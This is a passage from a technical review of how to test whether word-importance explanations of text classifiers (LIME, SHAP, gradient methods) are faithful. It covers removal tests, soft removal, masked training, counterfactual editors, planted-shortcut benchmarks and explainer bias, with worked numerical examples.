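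Chan and colleagues compared six measures, including all those in the table except infidelity and faithfulness correlation. They paired a real explanation of a text with random weights for the same text and counted how often each measure gave the real one the better score. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. With BERT as the classifier, the real explanation scored better in 77% of pairs on comprehensiveness, 74% on sufficiency, 68% on the fraction version of decision flip and only 8% on the top-term version. The last figure is low because removing one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations usually tie at 0.

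Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also took little computation, with five runs of the classifier per text, against an average of 39 for the fraction version of decision flip. Chan and colleagues recommend the pair for these reasons. They had to assume that a real explanation is more faithful than random weights, which is likely but not certain in each case. The 77% is still modest, since guessing would get 50%, so a removal score for a single text is weak evidence and judging a method takes many texts.

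### Choices that change the score

The test should use the same number of terms that users see, so if moderators see six terms, it should remove six. AOPC is more useful for comparing methods, because its result doesn't depend on a single length. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses lists of one to five tokens for short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens for long ones, partly to keep the remaining text from becoming too sparse.

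There are three common ways to remove a term. Deletion brings together the words on either side of it. Masking puts a placeholder where the term was, which makes sense for a model like BERT that was trained with such placeholders, but not for a model that wasn't. Replacement substitutes a neutral or unknown word. All three can produce unnatural text, and the classifier's output may change because of that as well as because the term is missing. A good check is to repeat the test with a second method and see whether the conclusion holds.

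If an explanation gives "free" a single weight, as LIME does by default, and the word appears four times, the test must remove all four occurrences. The random baseline should then remove about as much text, or the listed terms will have an unfair advantage. Many neural classifiers split rare words into pieces. If an explanation gives each piece a weight, the evaluator can add up the weights within a word and remove the whole word, since a leftover piece may still carry the word's meaning.

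Prompted language models raise a further problem because their input includes instructions as well as the text. Tropeano and colleagues calculated weights for both. When both have weights, words from the instructions can take up places on the list, and deleting them may stop the model from doing the task. To explain a decision about a text, it is safer to remove words only from the text.

The sign of the weights matters too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that give each feature a weight, describes the usual test as removing the terms with the largest absolute weights. This mixes terms that support the class with terms that count against it. Suppose a film review has a 0.70 probability of being positive, with weights of 0.30 for "superb" and −0.25 for "dull". If both weights are exactly right, deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.05, so an accurate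 explanation scores poorly. A better test removes the positive terms and checks whether the probability falls, then restores them, removes the negative terms and checks whether it rises. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, removes features in descending, ascending and random order, and averages the random result over several shuffles.

Every probability must be for the class that the classifier predicted from the full text, even if that class is wrong. In the spam example, removing the listed terms lowered the probability of spam from 0.92 to 0.35, which raised "not spam" to 0.65. Software that reports only the probability of the winning class would show 0.92 and then 0.65, a drop of 0.27 instead of 0.57.

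Differences in probability can also be small near 0 and 1 even when the odds change greatly. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.019, although the odds drop from 999:1 to 49:1. For very confident classifiers, one can also report the fall in the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which here is 6.9 − 3.9 = 3.0. Logit scores can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so they are not comparable with scores based on probabilities.

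Finally, the scores need to be averaged over many texts and reported with a confidence interval. The simplest way is to subtract each text's random baseline from its comprehensiveness and average the differences. Suppose 200 randomly chosen texts have an average difference of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.20 ± 0.04, or 0.16 to 0.24. Reporting the average for each predicted class also helps, because a good result for spam can hide a useless one for "not spam".

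### When the classifier returns only a label

A prompted language model may answer just "positive" or "negative", but its provider may still supply the log-probabilities of the words in the answer. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) describes taking the log-probabilities of the two labels as the first word of the answer from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If "positive" has a probability of 0.72 and "negative" 0.08, the rescaled values are 0.90 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the original probability belongs to other answers. If that share grows when terms are missing, the model may no longer be doing the task, and the rescaled values won't show this.

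Another option is to ask the model for a probability. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this, partly because SHAP's weights are generally more informative for probabilities than for bare labels. But the model generates that number as it does any other text, so the number may tend to be round and may not match how often the model would output each label. One can instead ask for the label 20 times, with random sampling, and use the share of "positive" answers. This takes 20 times as many queries, and the standard error is about 0.11 when the share is near one half, so small effects are hard to detect.

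If none of this is practical, labels alone are enough for a test over many texts. Suppose removing the listed terms changes the label of 90 out of 200 texts (45%), while removing random terms changes 12 (6%). The gap of 39 percentage points is good evidence that the listed terms matter. For sufficiency, one counts how often the label stays the same when only the listed terms remain.

As Chan and colleagues point out, whether a decision flips also depends on the class that the classifier gives to an empty text. If that class is "not spam", a "not spam" decision may stay the same even when every word is removed, however faithful the explanation is. Researchers should therefore report the rates separately for each class.

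### A deletion test on posts about depression

Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, combined four neural classifiers into one and checked LIME's explanations of its decisions. The two tasks were to find up to eight emotions, such as hopelessness or suicidal intent, in 6,037 Reddit posts, and to assign one of four severity levels to each of 13,804 social media posts. In the results tables, the combined classifier had an average F1 across classes of 77.4% for emotions and 79.6% for severity, though the abstract gives 80.4% and 79.9%.

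LIME used 5,000 to 10,000 altered texts per explanation. Islam and colleagues then masked its top terms one after another and recorded how far the probability had fallen after each step. Their score is the average of these falls over the first K terms:

AUC_del = (1/K) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top k terms)], for k = 1 to K

This is AOPC with one extra term removed at each step.

| Task | K = 5 | K = 10 |
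|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Severity | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |

For emotions, the falls averaged 0.13 over the first five steps and 0.25 over all ten, so they must have averaged 0.37 over the last five, which is a considerable effect. Islam and colleagues also point to the rise in the score from K = 5 to K = 10, but this is weak evidence, since removing any additional words would usually lower the probability.

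The study has no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to LIME's choice of words. The emotion posts average about 120 words, and masking ten random words would probably cause a much smaller fall than masking LIME's ten. The paper gives formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency but reports no results for them.

Other checks were more complete. With ten terms, the emotion score was 0.25 for masking, 0.28 for deletion and 0.23 for replacement with an "unknown" symbol, so the method of removal made little difference. Over five runs of LIME, the average Jaccard overlap of the top ten terms was 0.66 for emotions and 0.68 for severity, above the minimum of 0.60 that Islam and colleagues had set as a target. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight terms.

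In individual posts where the classifier had correctly found an emotion, LIME gave large weights to words such as "empty", "alone" and "hopeless". The weights were weaker where the classifier had missed an emotion, often because the writer used indirect language such as "nothing feels right". A faithful explanation should have weaker weights in these posts, since the classifier had not found much evidence for the emotion.

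Islam and colleagues write that they also provide "a brief human sanity check" of the explanations, but they do not say who did the checking or how, and they report no result. The study therefore tests faithfulness but not plausibility.

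## Why removal tests can mislead and disagree

A removal test compares a classifier's output for a real text with its output for the same text after terms are removed, which leaves a text that nobody would write. If the probability falls, the removed terms may have mattered, or the classifier may handle broken sentences badly. Even when the classifier handles broken sentences well, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders, so which one looks more faithful depends on the measure used.

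### Broken text

A text with words cut out is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. Ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for inputs like "I to this, it was". The random baseline corrects for part of this problem, because random deletions break sentences too. But they may break them differently, since the top three terms in a film review are often adjectives or verbs, while three random words are likely to include "the" or "of".

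Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on classification tasks in the usual way and then masked every word of the test texts. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a classifier should predict the most common class every time. The RoBERTa classifiers were less accurate than that, presumably because the masks affected their output. Anyone can run the same check on their own classifier before relying on a removal test.

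Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, estimated how many altered texts are out-of-distribution. They used the language model Gemma-2b to calculate the probability of 200 original sentences from film reviews, and flagged an altered sentence if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. For the general, instruction-following version of Gemma, at least 97% of sentences were flagged when the top terms were replaced with an "unknown" symbol. When the terms were deleted, 20% to 81% were flagged, depending on which of three explanation methods had chosen them. For a version fine-tuned (trained further) on film reviews, at most 2.3% were flagged under any method of removing words.

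Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's conclusion that fine-tuned classifiers cope well with damaged text may be too generous. They cite research showing that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text, so the low figure may partly reflect weaker detection. Madsen and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers were also fine-tuned, and masks still misled them. The result for the general version is more useful in practice. With a prompted language model, deletion is safer than placeholder symbols, but it can still mislead.

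### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft removal. It randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent each token in a neural classifier. The token's weight in the explanation, which must lie between 0 and 1, determines how many. If each token has 1,000 numbers, then in the soft version of comprehensiveness, a token with a weight of 0.9 loses about 900 of them and a token with a weight of 0.1 loses about 100. In soft sufficiency, the first token keeps about 900 and the second about 100. Because this applies to every token, there is no need to choose a cutoff in the ranked list of tokens.

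Zhao and Aletras tested whether soft removal improved the measures by using Chan and colleagues' comparison of real explanations with random weights. They applied it to five explanation methods based on attention or gradients, on four datasets. Overall, soft removal raised the share of correct choices from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency. However, the share fell for comprehensiveness on reading comprehension and for sufficiency on news articles.

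These are clear gains, but the results are still poor, since tossing a coin would give 50%. This is partly because ties count as failures, and the formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, so two explanations can easily tie.

Soft removal also has a flaw, because the weights determine how much of the text disappears. An explanation that gave every token a weight near 1 would score almost perfectly on both measures, since the comprehensiveness test would erase nearly the whole text and the sufficiency test would keep nearly all of it. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news report about a softball match, seems to show this flaw. A gradient method gave all the words similar weights, yet it scored 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, against 0.003 and 0.315 for random weights. Zhao and Aletras count the example as a success for the soft measures, because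 ordinary comprehensiveness could not separate the gradient method from random weights (0.186 against 0.194). But similar weights contain hardly any information about which words mattered, so the high scores probably come from the general level of the weights.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) that this bias is large. They tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, using a version of soft removal that keeps or erases each token as a whole. Random weights kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. The random weights scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency and beat six of the seven explanation methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, did better.

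Their remedy is to make every explanation keep the same expected share of the text. They raise all of an explanation's weights to a power α, chosen so that the average weight equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the weight of token i and m is the number of tokens. Suppose one explanation gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.16. The averages are 0.80 and 0.485, so the first explanation would keep more text. With a target of 0.65, α is 2 for the first explanation, which changes its weights to 0.81 and 0.49. For the second, α is 0.5, which changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.4. Both now average 0.65, and the ranking of the words is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

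With this correction, random weights had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models, as they should. Comprehensiveness improved less, and random weights still beat three of eight explanation methods on one model and two on the other. On yes/no questions, every method averaged more than 1.5 for one model, on a scale where 1 is the effect of erasing the entire input. Erasing part of the input therefore changed the output more than erasing all of it. A good explanation could do this by removing only the evidence for one answer, but random weights averaged 1.89, which suggests that damaged input still had an effect of its own. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may differ from natural text.

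Soft removal requires access to the classifier's internal values, so it cannot be used on a model available only through a provider's website or API. Neither study tested LIME, whose negative weights would need rescaling before soft removal could use them.

### Training the classifier on masked text

An older remedy is to remove the listed terms from the training texts too and retrain the classifier. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and tests the new classifier instead of the one in use. They instead train the classifier from the start to predict from whatever words remain. They leave half of the training texts whole and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others.

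On 16 datasets, this training did not reduce accuracy on whole texts, although it sometimes took about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked texts, the classifiers now did as well as always choosing the most common class. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the network's internal values, and it rarely flagged masked texts as unusual for these classifiers. Such a test can detect a mismatch but can't rule one out.

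With a classifier like this, a removal test is much easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues mask the top tokens in steps, for example 10% at a time, and compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy when random tokens are masked. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so an explanation that scores 0 is no better than random. On sentences from film reviews, weights obtained by masking one word at a time scored 51.6. Without their signs, the same weights scored 16.6, close to the 12.2 of a plain gradient method. Most of the advantage therefore came from separating words that support the class from words that count against it. Another gradient method scored −3.7, which is worse than random.

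The method is limited because it requires training the classifier this way before using it. It also relies on models like BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to handle some masked words in their original training. Madsen and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work.

### Filling the gaps with new words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid leaving gaps in the text. They train a second language model, the editor, on texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, so that it learns to complete a text to fit a given label. To test an explanation, they mask the explanation's top 10% of tokens and have the editor fill them in to fit the classifier's second choice of class. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace to change the decision, the more faithful they consider the explanation.

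The new texts were much closer to ordinary ones. For the instruction-following version of Gemma, between 1% and 11% of them were over the limit, depending on the editor and the explanation method. The rankings of explanation methods were also similar across three editors, whereas deletion and placeholder symbols gave inconsistent rankings for that version.

With the fine-tuned version on film reviews, the best gradient methods needed 32% to 36% of the tokens, while a random order and Kernel SHAP, a close relative of LIME, each needed 44% to 46%. With the instruction-following version on news articles, no method consistently beat a random order.

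The weakness of this test is that the inserted words can themselves change the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was dull" negative because of "dull", but a bad explanation lists "was". An editor can change the decision by replacing "was" with "wasn't", which gives the explanation credit it doesn't deserve. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

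An editor with no instruction to change the class would have the opposite problem. It might fill the gap in "The food was cold and the service was ___" with "terrible", restoring the evidence the test was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes the same trade-off for images. Replacements that look more natural remove less information, and using a model to fill in the missing area doesn't resolve this.

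Masked training is the most convincing of these remedies for a team that trains its own classifier. If the classifier can't be retrained, it is more practical to run the test with both deletion and fluent replacement, and to treat a result as doubtful if the two disagree.

### Opposite winners

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to "negative" for the review "I expected to love this film, but it was awful, simply dreadful". One explanation lists only "awful", and another only "expected".

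| Listed term | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| expected | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

"Expected" wins on comprehensiveness by 0.25 to 0.02, but "awful" wins on sufficiency, where lower is better, by 0.05 to 0.40.

This happens because "awful" and "dreadful" are redundant. Each is enough for a negative label, like "prize" and "winner" in the spam example. Nothing else in the review can replace "expected", and without it the text begins "I to love this film", which looks more like praise. But "expected" alone is hardly evidence for either label, so the probability stays near one half.

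Both measures are right, because the classifier would make the same decision without "awful" and could also make it from "awful" alone. If deleting "awful" and "dreadful" together lowered the probability to 0.30, the pair would have a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which testing single words could not reveal. Deleting a term together with words of similar meaning is therefore worthwhile when the term has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness.

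Another option is to recalculate the explanation after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues do. Once "awful" is gone, a good method should put "dreadful" at the top. But this tests the method rather than the first list, which is the only one a user sees.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids redundancy by testing on sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words. Deleting that word should change the sentiment in a known direction. A faithfulness score near zero on ordinary text could mean either that the explanations are bad or that the test is too insensitive. These simple sentences help to distinguish the two, because if the test also fails on them, the test is at fault.

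Reversals occur with real classifiers too. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of why a classifier had labelled "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME's explanation ranked best and the one from word omission, which deletes one word at a time, ranked worst when the measure was the share of words one must remove to change the decision. The two swapped places when the measure was sufficiency.

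Rankings averaged over a dataset can also reverse. For a classifier of film reviews, *DeepFaith* (2025) reports that LIME did better than a method that removes one feature at a time when the test restored the top words first, at 0.890 to 0.832 (higher is better). LIME did worse when the test deleted the top words first, at 0.551 to 0.199 (lower is better). This may be because LIME averages a word's effect over fragments of the text, and a test that builds the text up from nothing also uses fragments. The cop story example went the other way, though, so this is not a general rule.

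### A proof with four terms

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all disagree about a single decision. Their classifier gives a four-term text a score of 20. Deleting the terms one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations weight the terms differently, and each explanation's list consists of the two terms with the largest weights.

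| Weights of the four terms | Listed terms | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of every single deletion but scores worst on the other two.

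Keeping only terms 1 and 2 produces the same text as removing terms 3 and 4, so the score falls by 19 either way. That fall is bad for the first explanation, because its terms were not enough to support the decision, and good for the third, because the decision depended on its terms. This happens even with an ordinary classifier, where adding a term never lowers the score. Dividing all the scores and weights by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

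### Are some measures simply better?

One response to such conflicts is to test which measure works best. Chan and colleagues did this in their comparison of real explanations with random weights, where comprehensiveness and sufficiency identified the real explanation in about three quarters of pairs. Two measures based on correlation did nearly as well, at 67% and 73% for BERT, but needed an average of 87 classifier runs per text instead of five.

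They also proved that their assumption about the real explanations need not hold in every pair. For instance, if the random weights are more faithful in at most 5% of pairs, the result is wrong by at most five percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on the explanations being tested as well as the measure. For BERT on the same collection of film-review sentences, comprehensiveness scored the real explanation higher in 75% of pairs in Chan and colleagues' study but only 41% in Zhao and Aletras's. Zhao and Aletras used a rescaled formula and left out LIME and word omission, which probably do well on removal tests because they work by removing words themselves.

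*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) later extended the comparison to explanations written as sentences, using edited language models. Classifiers with planted shortcuts offer a more independent check, because researchers know the right answer in advance.

### What the list claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that comparing measures can't settle the matter. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of terms isn't a definite claim, since people can read it as any of the claims that the different measures test. Shanklin and colleagues call the general demand for faithfulness incompletely specified because it leaves open which of these claims must be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described it as "vague and incomplete".

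To support this, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: the altered texts to compare with the original, the change in output that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. Each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original measure does. The researchers infer that the measures define different quantities. If the measures were imperfect readings of one quantity, better measurement should bring them closer together, but it would not do so for "awful" and "expected".

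Their main example is the notice sent to rejected loan applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

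This counts against the Shapley method if the notice is meant to help people correct errors or improve their applications. Testing one factor at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither gets any credit, as with "awful" and "dreadful". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of method but doesn't fully determine it.

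The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because some disagreements do come from faulty measures. Decision flip for the top term, for instance, rarely separates two explanations. Huang and Chan corrected a different fault, a bias that gave explanations better scores because their weights were larger overall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives another example, a check that the weights add up to the total change in output. Some methods pass it by construction, so for them a pass is no evidence of quality. Comparisons like Chan and colleagues' can weed out bad measures, but they can't show whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency is the better measure for the review above, where both work properly and measure different things.

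The risk in Shanklin and colleagues' position is that if every measure can be justified by some purpose, a vendor can run them all and then choose a purpose to justify the one with the best score. Stating the claim and the measure before running the test prevents this. The following choices suit common uses of a list of terms.

| Use of the list | What it must get right | Suitable measure | Main caution |
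|---|---|---|---|
| A developer wants to know whether deleting newsgroup headers would change decisions | The decision depends on these terms | Comprehensiveness of the whole group of terms | Redundant words can hide the dependence |
| A moderator reads only the highlighted terms of a long post | These terms are enough for the decision | Sufficiency, with its own random baseline | A few isolated words are far from normal text |
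| An applicant wants to know which single correction would help | Changing this term alone would improve the result | Fall in probability for each term separately | Two redundant terms both get no credit |
| An analyst uses the weights to forecast the effect of edits | The weights match the changes in probability | Infidelity, tested on edits of the same kind | The weights must be in units of probability |
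| An auditor needs to know whether the list omits an important reason | Little support for the decision remains without these terms | Comprehensiveness, followed by a new explanation of the remaining text | Damaged text can lower the probability by itself |
| A team is choosing an explanation method | The method usually ranks the important terms first | AOPC for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, over many texts | The two may favour different methods, so report both |

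## Tests on classifiers whose reasons are known

Removal tests are indirect, and different removal measures can favour different explanations. Evaluation is simpler when the evaluator already knows which words the classifier uses, because they can count how many of those words the explanation lists. Nobody knows this for an ordinary neural classifier, so researchers either choose a classifier simple enough to read or train one on data altered to allow only one way of predicting the label.

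### Classifiers simple enough to read

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test in 2016 on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which adds up a number for each word and ignores most words, to separate positive from negative reviews. Both classifiers used at most ten words for any one review, so a correct explanation would list those words. LIME listed ten words per review, based on 15,000 altered texts, and found more than 90% of the words used, for both classifiers and both kinds of review.

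A simpler explainer, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the decision changed, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing one word from a text often has no effect on a tree's decision, as with "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review.

The 90% is recall, so it doesn't show how many wrong words LIME listed. If a tree used four words of a review, a ten-word list could contain all four and still have a precision of only 0.4. The test also didn't account for the size of the weights.

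In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) checked explainers' weights against the contributions that a logistic regression adds up to get the log-odds. Suppose an email contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, with coefficients of 0.6 and −0.6, and the classifier's constant is −0.2. The log-odds of spam are 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60. "Free" contributed 1.2 and "meeting" −0.6, so an explainer applied to the log-odds should return those weights.

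Across 20 datasets, the rank correlation between the true contributions and the weights from LIME or SHAP was sometimes close to zero or negative. This is weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than it seems, because the example that Rahnama and colleagues show uses numerical medical data. SHAP compares each value with an average, while their true contributions compare it with zero. Zero is a more natural baseline for text, where it means that a word has been deleted.

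Which method came closest to the true contributions also depended on how they measured similarity. LIME was closest by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, but a method that swaps in values from other cases was closest by rank correlation. They prefer rank correlation but warn that it is less reliable when many features hardly matter, because the order of those features is random. Most words in a text hardly matter, so comparing only the top terms works better for text.

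### Planting a shortcut

Tests on simple classifiers reveal little about how well an explainer works on a neural network, where explainers can disagree completely. For one sentence from a film review, a gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest weight of any word, while LIME gave it the lowest. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a six-step test that has a right answer even for a neural network.

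1. Choose a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the label from certain tokens alone.
2. Copy some texts from the real data, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule. Add these texts to the training data, and make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier is almost always right on the shortcut test set and that the second does no better than chance.
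5. Run each explainer on the first classifier's decisions.
6. Measure how high the inserted tokens come in each explanation.

The fourth step makes the answer trustworthy. If only the classifier trained on data with the shortcut can predict the labels, it must be using the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues planted three shortcuts. In the simplest, the token "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added single tokens to some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that a token on its own did not predict the label. The inserted examples made each dataset 20% larger.

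The datasets were short sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. The classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. On the shortcut test sets, every classifier trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Training on mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

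The ordinary words of a review may support the same label as the shortcut, so the inserted tokens may not be the most important ones. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always reversed the original label, and they got very similar results.

### The best explainer depends on the settings

Precision is the share of inserted tokens among an explainer's top terms, taking one term for the single-token shortcut and two for the others. These are averages over the three datasets, with 3,000 altered texts for LIME:

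| Explainer | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, from zeros | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
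| Integrated gradients, from placeholders | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Random weights averaged 0.03 to 0.06 on the LSTM, so every explainer found something.

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into weights differently. A neural network represents each token by hundreds of numbers, so each token's gradient also has hundreds of numbers, which the explainer must reduce to one weight. On BERT, taking their length as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares) gave almost perfect results. Taking their mean, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, gave very poor results. Integrated gradients average the gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one. On BERT, changing the blank input from zeros to placeholder tokens raised precision for the single token from 0.43 to 0.80.

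The length of the gradient was the best choice for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. A published result for "gradients" is therefore of little use without the settings and the type of classifier.

LIME was reliable for single tokens, given enough altered texts. On the Wikipedia comments with BERT, its precision was 0.67 with 100 altered texts, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Replacing words with an "unknown" token worked better on average than deleting them, which is the LIME package's default.

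Precision can miss a serious failure on two-token shortcuts. On full film reviews with BERT, LIME's precision for the token-in-context shortcut was 0.77, but a reader would have had to go down to the 97th term in its ranking, on average, to find both tokens. When terms were ranked by the length of the gradient, the reader would have had to go only to the second term, on average. LIME often ranked one token at the top and the other far down, so a user with a ten-term list would have seen only half of the rule.

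Bastings and colleagues ran each test once, on English texts with two classes, using two types of classifier that are now old. Their ranking of explainers is therefore weak evidence about which explainers work best today, but their protocol works with any classifier one can train.

### Cues in ordinary words

Artificial tokens are unusually easy to spot. *GECOBench* (2024) instead tests explainers with BERT on sentences in which known gendered words determine the label. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses the same data, where a pair of sentences might differ only in "sister" and "brother". Since the classifier predicts gender, these words must drive its decision. But if a sentence contains both "she" and "her", the classifier needs only one of them, and an explanation that lists only that one is wrongly marked down for missing the other.

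Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, placed a cue throughout each text. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else could predict the labels, so a classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time. Their classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles.

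They first tested attention as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so someone reading the attention weights would not have guessed that the classifier relied almost entirely on articles. Over eleven training runs, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

The spread of the cue can't be the whole reason. Zhou and colleagues also trained systems that select some words and classify the text from those alone, and most of these selected the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random decoys. They then selected some of the decoys too, which would mislead a reader about where the evidence was.

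This text experiment did not include LIME. LIME would probably detect the original cue easily, because by default it treats all occurrences of "the" as one term. A cue made of many different words would be harder to detect.

### When no word should matter

An explainer may also be biased toward certain words or positions regardless of what the classifier does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases using data that contained nothing to learn. Each text was 20 tokens in random order, with a random label. The first dataset used "table", "the" and full stops, the second only full stops and commas, and the third 20 different punctuation marks. Each had 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

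Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a version released in 2024, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. They then recorded which token each of six explainers ranked first. An unbiased explainer should rank each position and each type of token first equally often. They measured the difference from this even spread with Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. An explainer that chose the first position about three quarters of the time and the others equally often would score about 0.66.

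These are averages over the three datasets for four of the explainers:

| Explainer | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token type: BERT | Token type: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias. With full stops and commas, it scored 0.66 on ModernBERT and was strongly biased towards the start of the text. Overall, explanations for ModernBERT, the newer classifier, had less position bias than those for BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

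It is harder to say whether the explainers were wrong, because a classifier that has learned nothing useful still gives slightly different probabilities to different texts, and its output may really depend most on the first token. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the classifier's preferences with the explainer's. To separate them, they compared explainers on the same classifiers. In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the explainer that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias, and they conclude that the bias probably comes from the explainer. But this pattern is partly automatic, because if five explainers have little position bias, a sixth with a strong bias will also differ most from the others.

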